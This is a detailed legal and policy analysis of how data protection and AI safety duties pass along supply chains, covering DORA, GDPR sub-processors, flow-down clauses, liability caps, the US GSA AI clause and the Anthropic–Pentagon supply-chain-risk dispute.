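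On 31 July 2026 the three supervisory authorities issued a statement on the technology risks that financial firms face from frontier AI models (the most capable ones). They expect firms to get better at preventing and detecting attacks, and Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) warns AI suppliers that banks will scrutinise their security and subcontracting more closely as a result. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the authorities have also started asking some of the critical providers they oversee how those providers assess and reduce frontier AI risks. Linklaters, another law firm, expects the answers to shape future oversight. The statement focuses mainly on attackers using AI against banks, and gives less attention to the risk of a bank's own AI system making bad decisions.

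Direct oversight of the developer could help with that problem too, if the authorities used it that way. The Lead Overseer assesses the quality and security of a provider's services, how it tests its systems, and whether it promptly reports material incidents to financial firms. It could recommend that the developer report known faults in its model directly to the banks that depend on it, including those that bought the model as part of another company's product. The developer could decline and explain why. If it accepted, the warning about freelancers would reach Paris without passing through Dublin or the German firm, and the bank would only have to forward it to São Paulo.

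## GDPR: data protection duties between controllers, processors and group companies

DORA's mandatory clauses do not clearly reach the US developer, which is at the third tier of the French bank's supply chain, but data protection law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company that hires another to handle personal data must bind it to the same duties, however long the chain gets. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, such as the details in a loan applicant's bank statements.

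Each company's duties depend on what it decides about the data. The controller decides why and how to use the data, a processor handles it on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is another company that the processor hires. The bank is the controller of its applicants' data, and the German firm is its processor. The Irish subsidiary, the US developer and the US cloud company are sub-processors. If the developer decided to train its next model on the bank statements, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal ground.

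Common ownership does not change these roles. The Irish subsidiary needs a processing contract with its parent. The French bank also needs one with its Brazilian subsidiary, which scores applicants through the bank's account, so that the bank handles Brazilians' data on the subsidiary's behalf.

### What Article 28 passes down the chain

Article 28 requires the German firm to get the bank's written authorisation before it hires the Irish subsidiary. This can be specific, for one named company, or general. With a general authorisation, the firm must tell the bank about any new sub-processor in advance so that the bank can object. Software companies with many customers usually ask for the general kind, since one customer could otherwise hold up a change for all the others.

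The firm then has to impose on the sub-processor the same data protection duties that it owes the bank. The main ones are:

- to use the data only on the controller's documented instructions;
- to keep them secure and confidential;
- to help the controller with people's requests, data breaches and risk assessments;
- to delete or return the data at the end;
- to provide proof of compliance and allow audits.

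If the sub-processor fails in these duties, the German firm remains fully liable to the bank. The bank has no contract with the developer, but it can claim against the German firm, which can claim against the Irish subsidiary, and so on down the chain. But if a leak costs the bank 30 million euros and the German firm has 5 million, the bank can recover at most 5 million from the firm, and the contract may cap damages at less than that.

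Breach notices go up the same chain. If a hacker copies the applicants' statements from the cloud company's servers, each processor must tell the company that hired it "without undue delay". The bank then has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The bank hears of the breach only after four notices. If each takes two days and the bank uses its full 72 hours, the authority hears on the eleventh day, and it would be hard to say which company was late. With a 24-hour limit in every contract, the authority would hear by the seventh day.

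The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, separately from the AI Act amendments of July 2026. The proposal would extend the deadline for notifying the authority of a breach from 72 hours to 96, and would require that notice only for breaches likely to pose a high risk. It would not change Article 28.

### How far down the bank has to check

In 2024 Denmark's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how much a controller must know about its sub-processors. The EDPB, where the EU's national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, answered in *Opinion 22/2024* (2024). The opinion does not bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow it.

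Some duties are the same whatever the risk. The controller must always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, according to the National Law Review. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the controller needs a description of the processing and of who is responsible for what. Processors should supply these details without waiting for a request, according to BDK Advokati's *EDPB Opinion 22/2024*.

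The bank also has to check that every company in the chain can meet the GDPR's requirements. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that this duty applies at any level of risk, but that the risk may affect how thoroughly the controller checks. The bank need not read every contract, and can decide case by case whether it has to see one to show that it has complied (Mondaq covers this part of the opinion in most detail). It would be sensible to ask for the contract between the Irish subsidiary and the developer for a credit scorer that reads thousands of people's bank statements, while the companies' names and a short check would probably be enough for an app that books meeting rooms.

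A bank with 200 software suppliers that each use 30 sub-processors has to keep 6,000 entries up to date just to list them. It will depend on lists that the suppliers publish, and it learns little from a company's name about how well that company protects data.

### Two instruments for sending data abroad

Further rules apply when data leave the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Companies need no extra safeguard if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. It has done so for Brazil and for US companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. For most other transfers, companies use standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules.

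The European Commission wrote the standard contractual clauses, and the sender and recipient of the data sign them without changing the substance. The current version, from 2021, has a module for each combination of controller and processor. If the developer had not joined the Data Privacy Framework, it and its Irish subsidiary could sign the module for two processors. The developer would promise to follow instructions, use the data only for the agreed purpose, keep them secure, report breaches and bind any further sub-processor. Loan applicants could enforce many of these promises without having signed the clauses.

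But a contract between two companies cannot bind a government. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice held that a company relying on standard contractual clauses must check whether the law of the recipient's country would stop the recipient from keeping its promises. If it would, the company must either add protection, such as encrypting the data and keeping the key in Europe, or stop sending the data.

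Binding corporate rules serve the same purpose inside a corporate group. The group writes one set of rules, makes it legally binding on every participating company, and gets a data protection authority to approve it. This process is slow, but it suits a group with many members. Twelve companies could otherwise need 66 separate contracts, one for each pair, although many groups avoid this by putting the standard clauses into one agreement that every member signs.

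Under binding corporate rules, a group member in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU, unless it can prove that the foreign member was not responsible. A French applicant whose data the US parent misused could therefore claim against the Irish subsidiary, whose assets a European court can reach. The AI Act has no equivalent for cases where the parent fails to run a required safety test. Binding corporate rules bind only the group, so the German firm and the cloud company still need their own contracts.

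### Anthropic as a sub-processor in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, shows how Article 28 applies to a general-purpose model. Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot in September 2025. At first, Microsoft's data protection addendum, the contract that covers Article 28, did not apply to Claude, and neither did its commitments on audits and data location, according to a Microsoft notice quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025). Customers who turned Claude on dealt with Anthropic under Anthropic's terms.

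Anthropic became a Microsoft sub-processor in January 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft's terms and data protection addendum now cover Claude, and Anthropic works under Microsoft's oversight. Microsoft explains in its overview of AI sub-processors that these suppliers must pass a security and privacy assessment and may use customers' data only to provide the service. It adds that customers can subscribe to notices of changes to the list of sub-processors.

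If a loan officer at the French bank pastes a freelancer's bank statement into Copilot and Claude summarises it, the bank is the controller, Microsoft is the processor and Anthropic is the sub-processor. Amazon and Google form a further tier, because Anthropic did most of its processing in their data centres, as Berry (2026) pointed out in *Data Risks* in January. The bank needs those two companies' details too.

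European customers mostly accept or refuse all this through a setting in Copilot's administration page. Microsoft initially left Claude off by default in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries and the UK. Claude was outside its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. As an exception, Microsoft turned Claude on by default in Excel and PowerPoint for many of these customers from 4 May 2026, although processing remained outside the boundary, according to its notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*.

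*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced on 5 November that Claude processing would move inside the boundary by the end of the year, and described the general setting as off by default in the EU. Nine days later, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reported that on 9 December Microsoft would turn Claude on for every EU and EFTA organisation that had never chosen a setting. An administrator who read only the first announcement could reasonably have thought that Claude would stay off if they did nothing. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK customers get the same change on the same day, although Anthropic processes their data in the United States.

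This kind of default is probably compatible with Article 28, since a general authorisation lets a customer accept a new sub-processor by staying silent. But in the EDPB's view, the final decision belongs to the controller. A bank that never looked at the setting would find it hard to show that it had decided anything or checked Anthropic.

The bank can turn Claude off before or after 9 December, or allow it only for certain staff. Many software customers have less choice, and often have to cancel a service if they object to a sub-processor. If the bank refuses Claude, it may lose some features, possibly including Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across Microsoft's apps and uses Anthropic's models. The bank cannot limit Claude to the Office apps, because Microsoft is retiring that option.

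Anthropic's advanced models have different terms:

| | Most Claude models in Copilot | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's role | Microsoft's sub-processor | "Independent" processor |
| Contract that covers the data | Microsoft's terms and addendum | Anthropic's terms and addendum |
| Company liable to the customer for Anthropic's failures | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Default in the EU from 9 December 2026 | On | Off |

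The difference comes from a safety measure. Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs of these models for 30 days for "trust and safety purposes", as quoted in Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview*. Anthropic keeps them for up to two years if its software flags a violation of its usage policy. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft hesitated over these retention periods.

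Anthropic has a good reason to keep the data, because somebody who wants help with a weapon may spread the questions over several days. But Microsoft is then no longer liable to the bank for Anthropic, and applicants' bank statements may stay on Anthropic's servers for a month. Anthropic's status as a processor is also open to challenge. A company that keeps data for its own purposes looks more like a controller, and an authority would go by what Anthropic does with the data, whatever the contract calls it.

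### TikTok: a transfer that failed inside one group

Microsoft and Anthropic can bargain with each other, but companies with the same owner have little reason to enforce contracts against one another. TikTok's Irish company, which is responsible for European users' data, relied on standard contractual clauses with group companies in China, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) found that this was not enough.

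TikTok stored the data in the United States and Singapore, but staff in China could access them remotely. The DPC, which began its inquiry in September 2021, treated this access as a transfer to China, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

In the clauses, the Chinese companies promised to protect the data to a European standard. The Irish company had to verify that Chinese law allowed them to do so. Its own assessment had identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differ materially from EU standards. The DPC concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how well the data were protected in China, so it could not choose adequate extra safeguards or show that the promises would be kept. TikTok said it had never received a request for European users' data from the Chinese authorities, but this did not satisfy the duty to demonstrate protection in advance.

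On 30 April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok 530 million euros. The GDPR allowed a fine this large because its cap depends on the whole group's turnover. Of the total, 45 million euros was for TikTok's failure to tell users in its privacy policy about access to their data from China. The DPC also ordered TikTok to bring its processing into compliance within six months or suspend the transfers, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025).

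TikTok appealed on 11 grounds, and the Irish courts let the transfers continue in the meantime. The High Court thought that the risk to users was limited and temporary, and that TikTok's loss from a suspension would be almost impossible to quantify, the broadcaster RTÉ reported. As one condition, TikTok had to tell its users about the decision in clear language, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The Supreme Court left the arrangement in place in April 2026.

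The High Court decided the main appeal on 3 June 2026. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension. By that account, the fine also remained in place, and the court gave a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June. TikTok could keep sending data to China while the DPC reconsidered, almost five years after the inquiry began.

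An AI developer could easily end up in TikTok's position. Suppose its Irish subsidiary stores customers' prompts in Dublin, and a sister company in India employs the people who review prompts that the developer's software flags as dangerous. Each time a reviewer opens a prompt that contains personal data, the group transfers data to India. Standard contractual clauses would be a sensible basis for the transfer, but the Irish subsidiary would first need to study Indian surveillance law and record its conclusion.

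### Which AI safety duties the chain carries

The GDPR requires companies along the chain to secure personal data, report incidents involving it and limit how they use it. The developer must protect the bank statements, report any leak of them and use them only as instructed. Processors must also help the controller with risk assessments when processing is likely to put people at high risk.

Human oversight is mostly the bank's duty. The GDPR restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone, and in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The German firm must help the bank when an applicant exercises rights under this rule, but the GDPR does not require the developer to build a model that a loan officer can easily overrule.

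The GDPR nearly covers the fault with freelancers' incomes. A wrong estimate of a person's income is inaccurate personal data, and the freelancer can demand that the bank correct it. The bank would then have good reason to ask the German firm what went wrong. But the developer need not warn anyone when its testers discover the fault, because the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security, and here nobody has lost, leaked or altered any data by accident or attack. The standard contractual clauses oblige a recipient to report inaccurate data only if it "has received" that data. The developer received correct bank statements, and the error arose when its model read them.

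No duty arises if the testers used invented bank statements, because those are not about any real person. Nor would the GDPR require the developer to tell its Irish subsidiary, the German firm or the bank if the testers found that the model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If thieves copied the model's weights, the GDPR would require the developer to report the theft only if somebody could extract personal data from the weights, which the EDPB accepts is possible for some models. For anything else, the German firm would need its contract with the Irish subsidiary to cover faults and thefts whether or not they involve personal data.

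## Contract clauses that pass safety duties down the supply chain

A promise between the Irish subsidiary and the German firm does not bind the French bank or anyone else down the chain. To extend a duty further, companies use flow-down clauses, which require the other party to impose the same duty on its own subcontractors or customers. DORA and the GDPR prescribe some of these clauses. Companies and public buyers write the rest themselves, so the content of those clauses depends on bargaining power.

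### The four parts of a flow-down clause

Suppose the US developer wants a person to look at every loan that its model suggests refusing. A complete clause would have four parts:

- the duty: a loan officer must review each refusal before the applicant hears of it;
- the instruction to repeat it: the customer must put this duty, and this instruction, into its contract with anyone who gets the system from it;
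- the right to check: the customer must keep records of the reviews and show them on request;
- the sanction: the developer may suspend access if the customer breaks the rule.

Drafters can easily leave out the words "and this instruction". Without them, the German firm must bind the French bank, but the bank need not bind its Brazilian subsidiary. The US defence department's main cybersecurity clause avoids this mistake because its paragraph (m) requires contractors to copy the clause into certain subcontracts, "including this paragraph (m)", so subcontractors at every tier must do the same.

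Even a complete clause gives the developer no claim against the bank. If the bank skips the reviews, the developer has to complain to the Irish subsidiary's customer, the German firm, which then decides whether to confront its own customer.

### What model vendors ask of their customers

Anthropic's commercial terms let a customer use its models in products for "its own customers and end users", which makes a supply chain possible. Most of the duties passed down that chain come from Anthropic's usage policy, which lists forbidden and restricted uses.

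OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbade customers to automate high-stakes credit decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, required review by a qualified professional and disclosure of AI involvement for outputs about creditworthiness, but only in consumer-facing uses. It is unclear whether the scorer is consumer-facing, because the applicant never sees the model's output, but that output may determine whether they get a loan.

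The requirement to pass these duties on is weaker. In an older version of its terms, Anthropic required customers to follow its policy and to use "reasonable efforts to ensure the same of its customers or other end users". Anthropic (2024) used the same wording for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud service. Under such a term, the German firm could argue that a sentence in its manual was a reasonable effort. It would not have to put the policy into its contract with the bank, or make the bank do the same for São Paulo.

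Anthropic's terms for schools are stricter: "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms". A school that signs this could be in breach whenever a pupil breaks the policy, even if it tried hard to prevent that. The pupil has signed nothing, so the pressure falls on the school, which has to work out how to pass the rule on.

Vendors' terms include some ways to check compliance. The older Anthropic terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. The 2024 terms for Google's cloud also let Anthropic receive usage data to monitor compliance, such as the volume of a customer's requests, though volume would not show whether a loan officer reviewed anything.

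The sanction is the easiest part for a vendor to apply, because the vendor can suspend access without going to court. According to ConductAtlas, a site whose software summarises companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 allowed the company to suspend access without liability over a security or compliance issue. But suspension can also harm companies in the chain that complied. If staff in São Paulo break the policy and the developer suspends the German firm's account, every lender that uses the scorer loses it, including those that reviewed each refusal carefully.

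### The chance that a clause survives the whole chain

The chances multiply along the chain, as they did for the warning about freelancers. If each company passes a clause on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the clause gets through *n* links with probability *pⁿ*. The review rule has to cross five links to reach a loan officer in São Paulo, going from the developer to its Irish subsidiary, then to the German firm, the bank, the Brazilian subsidiary and the officer.

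| Chance of passing each link | After 2 links | After 4 links | After 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI contracts. Still, the formula implies that for the rule to reach the loan officer nine times in ten, each of the five links would have to work about 98% of the time (0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.979). One careless company can undo the care of the rest. Four links at 0.95 and one at 0.3 give a combined probability of 0.24, the same as four links at 0.7.

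In practice the links are not independent. Companies in one industry often use the same template or answer to the same regulator, so failures to pass on a clause tend to cluster in the same chains. Suppose that in half of all chains every company uses a template containing the clause and always passes it on, while in the other half each company passes it on 80% of the time. The average is still 90% per link, but the clause gets through five links in 66% of chains, compared with 59% if the links were independent. Shared practices therefore help in this example, but they also mean that one bad template can remove the clause from thousands of contracts.

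Dependence can also make each company less likely to act, because it trusts the other to do so. The German firm may drop the review rule because it assumes that a bank's own lawyers will insist on one, while the bank assumes that the software enforces it.

The formula covers only whether the clause gets into a supplier's contract. A company may sign the clause and ignore it, which is why the American defence department has spent years on checking compliance.

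### US defence contracts: a clause and a certificate

The department's clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, is part of its supplement to the federal purchasing rules and protects sensitive but unclassified military information. A contractor that holds such information on its systems must meet 110 security requirements in a standard from NIST, the US standards agency. The contractor must also pass the clause to subcontractors whose work involves the information or who provide support critical to operations. Any outside cloud company that stores the information for the contractor must meet a comparable federal standard.

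The incident rule suits long supply chains especially well because a subcontractor that discovers a cyberattack must report it directly to the department within 72 hours, then give the report's number to the company above it. Under the GDPR, a breach notice instead passes up the chain one company at a time.

For years the department relied largely on contractors' statements that they met the 110 requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet them. In 2022 Merrill Research surveyed 300 defence contractors for CyberSheath, and 87% had a self-assessed score below 70 on a scale from −203 to 110. In CyberSheath's 2024 survey, only 4% considered themselves fully ready for certification. CyberSheath sells compliance services, so it profits from alarming figures, and its surveys covered contractors in general, so they are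 only indirect evidence about subcontractors. But small firms deep in a supply chain have less money for security and are unlikely to do much better.

A company's self-reported score can be far from accurate. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in 2021, but its own consultant later put the figure at −142. The company corrected its report only after the government subpoenaed it. It had also let an outside firm host its email without making sure the firm met the required standard. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had defrauded the government.

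The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which entered contracts in November 2025. Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet all 110, and many need an outside assessor to confirm that they do. The department estimated that about 35% of some 221,000 companies would need an outside assessment. It scheduled 10 November 2026 as the date from which this assessment would normally be required for contracts involving the more sensitive information.

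A contractor must check that a subcontractor has the right certificate before hiring it. This makes false promises harder to pass down the chain, because each company has something to inspect before signing. The contractor still has to ask the subcontractor for proof, since it cannot look up another company's score in the government's database.

The scheme works because assessors can check a list of specific requirements, such as whether staff need two factors to log in. Few AI safety duties come with such a list. An assessor could check that the German firm keeps records of its tests, but it would be harder to check that the model estimates income accurately, because that depends on whose income it is, which documents are used and which version of the model is tested.

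### The US government's AI clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, announced the final text of a contract clause for large language models in late September 2026. The clause took effect on 19 October. It is formally a deviation from GSA's regulations, so the agency can use it at once and hold a full rulemaking later.

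The US General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause doesn't cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI. The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that handles government data. It must make "best efforts" to vet them, collect attestations from them, and tell the government within 72 hours about a material violation.

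GSA's June draft tied the flow-down to named roles such as developer and integrator. The final clause ties it to handling the agency's data, a change that Nvidia had asked for, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The definition of a subcontractor includes suppliers to other subcontractors. If a US agency bought the German firm's scorer for a small-business loan programme, the clause would have to reach both the Irish subsidiary and the American developer, provided that both handled the agency's data.

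The clause's safety terms require contractors to use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and have it acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors must report within seven calendar days any material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens guardrails or degrades performance. The government may run its own automated tests and stop using the model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value ($500,000 on a $2 million order).

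The seven-day notice would cover the fault with freelancers' incomes only if a new version of the model had introduced it. If the model had always misread irregular incomes and the testers had only now noticed, the term would not require a notice, because nothing would have changed. A buyer that wants to hear about old faults has to ask for notice of newly discovered limitations as well as changes.

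It may also be hard to get a developer to sign. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that AI companies with no government contract may not know that they are supporting one. They were commenting on the June draft, but changing the test from roles to data does not help a developer find out whose data it is processing. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the draft's flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. In the final text, contractors need not pass on the rules about foreign ownership for models whose code and data are published along with their weights, but this exception does not cover models with only published weights. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports both relief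 at the changes and worry about how the clause would work in practice.

The first draft of the US General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's policies. The June draft dropped both provisions, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) explain. The final clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, but a vendor's ban on a particular use still seems to apply if it doesn't conflict with the clause.

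### The EU's model clauses for public buyers

The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary, and a city or hospital that uses them attaches them to its own contract.

The full version turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into promises to the buyer. The supplier must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet agreed levels of accuracy. It must also help the buyer explain individual decisions and submit to audits. The corresponding rules of the Act don't apply until December 2027, but a hospital can enforce these clauses as soon as it signs them, which is a good reason to use them. A private bank could copy them into its own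 contracts.

The clauses' main limit is that a German supplier could accept all of them and still be unable to comply if the developer of its model refuses to say how it tested the model. The clauses also leave price, intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract.

### Who bears the loss: caps, warranties and indemnities

A supplier that breaks a safety clause owes damages, but AI vendors usually limit them. In 2025, Stanford Law School's CodeX centre published figures from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts. Among the AI vendors covered, 88% capped their own liability and 38% capped the customer's. Only 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of software vendors generally. The contracts came from TermScout's database and may not be typical. Large customers negotiate better terms in private agreements, so public terms are mainly evidence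 of what small firms have to accept.

According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic's business customers cannot recover lost profits or other indirect losses, and they can recover direct losses only up to the fees they paid in the previous 12 months. The site adds that European or British law may limit such clauses if a court finds them unreasonable.

To see how liability caps work along a supply chain, suppose the scorer's errors cost the bank 3 million euros in losses it can claim under the contracts. The bank pays the German firm 500,000 euros a year, and the firm pays the Irish subsidiary 80,000. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees.

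| Company | Recovers from its supplier | Loss it keeps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bank | €500,000 | €2,500,000 | 83% |
| German firm | €80,000 | €420,000 | 14% |
| Developer's group | Nothing | €80,000 | 3% |

Only the testers at the group that made the faulty model knew of the fault, but the group bears just 3% of the loss, so it has little financial reason to send the warning. The German firm could lose five times as much as its supplier. Much of the bank's real loss would probably not count, because the interest it would have earned from freelancers who could have repaid is lost profit.

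Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal claims, do little about this. Since 2024, Anthropic has promised to defend paying customers against claims that its models' outputs infringe copyright. Customers must defend Anthropic against claims that arise from uses its terms forbid. If a rejected applicant sued because the bank had skipped the human review, liability could therefore pass from the bank to the developer's customer, while the developer was protected.

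Warranties could offer more protection. The German firm could ask the Irish subsidiary to guarantee that it has disclosed every known fault affecting bank statements, with a higher liability cap if it breaks that promise. A developer can reasonably refuse to guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be wrong, but it has much less reason to refuse a guarantee about disclosure, since it fully controls whether it passes on what it knows. Audit rights are harder to get, even for EU banks, which can use DORA to support their demands.

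### Anthropic and the Pentagon: a customer that refused the vendor's limits

In all these examples, the customer either accepts the vendor's usage policy or ignores it. In early 2026, the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, openly refused to accept a vendor's policy.

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered it to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

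The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

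The label mattered to companies outside the dispute. Hegseth had written that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Taken literally, this would have forced a cloud company to choose between hosting Claude and selling to the Pentagon.

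The government's lawyers later described a much narrower restriction in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the label applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific military project. Contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department told them otherwise. Those statements concerned one of the two laws the Pentagon had used. Its order under the other law covers Claude in the department's information systems, including those that contractors run.

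Other companies could still lose access to Claude. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned in March that prime contractors might tell their subcontractors not to use Anthropic's products on covered work. A prime contractor has good reason to go further than the law requires, because banning Claude outright is cheaper than tracing which subcontractor's software runs on it. Here an instruction may have spread further down the chain than the government said it should, whereas safety clauses usually don't spread far enough.

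Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief that it had to sue in two courts because the two laws have different routes of appeal. A federal judge in California suspended one designation on 26 March, and in August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused in April to block the exclusion while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk the law covered.

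The government's main argument was that a commander cannot rely on a system that its maker might change or withdraw over a policy disagreement. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary favourable to the government, described the concern as vendor restrictions that could interfere with essential military operations. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for the two forbidden purposes, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported, so on its account the dispute was over who decides how Claude may be used.

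Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could have bought another product. Its lawyer argued that the law required less intrusive measures than a label normally used for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In its petition for a rehearing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also argues that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

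The government has a strong case that it need not accept a supplier's conditions. Its security argument is harder to limit to this case, because any vendor that hosts a model, updates it and can suspend an account has the same kind of influence. Those powers also make a usage policy enforceable. If a right to check and a right to suspend can make a vendor a security risk, vendors that want military contracts have a reason to give up both. But a vendor's prohibition has little effect if the customer can ignore it without consequence, and Anthropic could hardly promise the public that Claude would not do these things while selling it with no such limit.

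The exclusion remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

The rest of the federal government has kept buying Claude. On 27 October GSA announced a 40% discount on Claude usage for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). A software firm that builds on Claude can therefore sell its product to a civilian agency, but needs a different model for the version that runs in the Pentagon's systems.

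## Cloud companies: hosting models and screening customers

A vendor that sells its model through a cloud company shares the power to suspend customers or gives it up. In the chain described so far, the US cloud company only rents the developer the machines that run the model. Cloud companies also resell models through marketplaces, online catalogues where customers pick a model and pay for it on their ordinary cloud bill. The best known are Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's model catalogue and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own models, and all three have invested in Anthropic, so a cloud company may be a developer's supplier, reseller, rival and shareholder at once.

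### Buying Claude through Amazon Bedrock

Suppose the German firm builds its credit scorer on Anthropic's Claude and buys access through Bedrock. It opens an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and accepts Amazon's terms. To use Claude it must also accept Anthropic's terms, which include the usage policy.

In late 2025, AWS's documentation described a form that new customers had to fill in before using Claude, giving their company's name, website, industry and intended use. AWS passed the answers to Anthropic, so the developer learned who its direct customer was. Anthropic would not learn about the French bank unless the German firm mentioned it.

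After that, AWS sees much more of what customers do than Anthropic does. According to its documentation, AWS automatically checked prompts and outputs for abuse and did not share them with the developers whose models it sold. AWS could ask a customer to explain how it was using a model, and suspend access if the customer would not comply. Anthropic wrote the usage policy, but would normally depend on AWS to notice a breach and act on it.

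Other marketplaces divide the work differently. When Claude became available in Microsoft Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model on its own infrastructure and handled the data under its own terms, while Microsoft handled access and billing. Anthropic could therefore look for misuse itself. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud let the company receive usage data. A buyer that wants to know who might read its applicants' bank statements has to check the arrangement for each marketplace, and sometimes for each model.

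The form could also help with the fault in the example. If a developer found that its model misread irregular incomes, it could search the forms for customers that score loans and warn them. But the search would miss a firm that had described its use as "document analysis".

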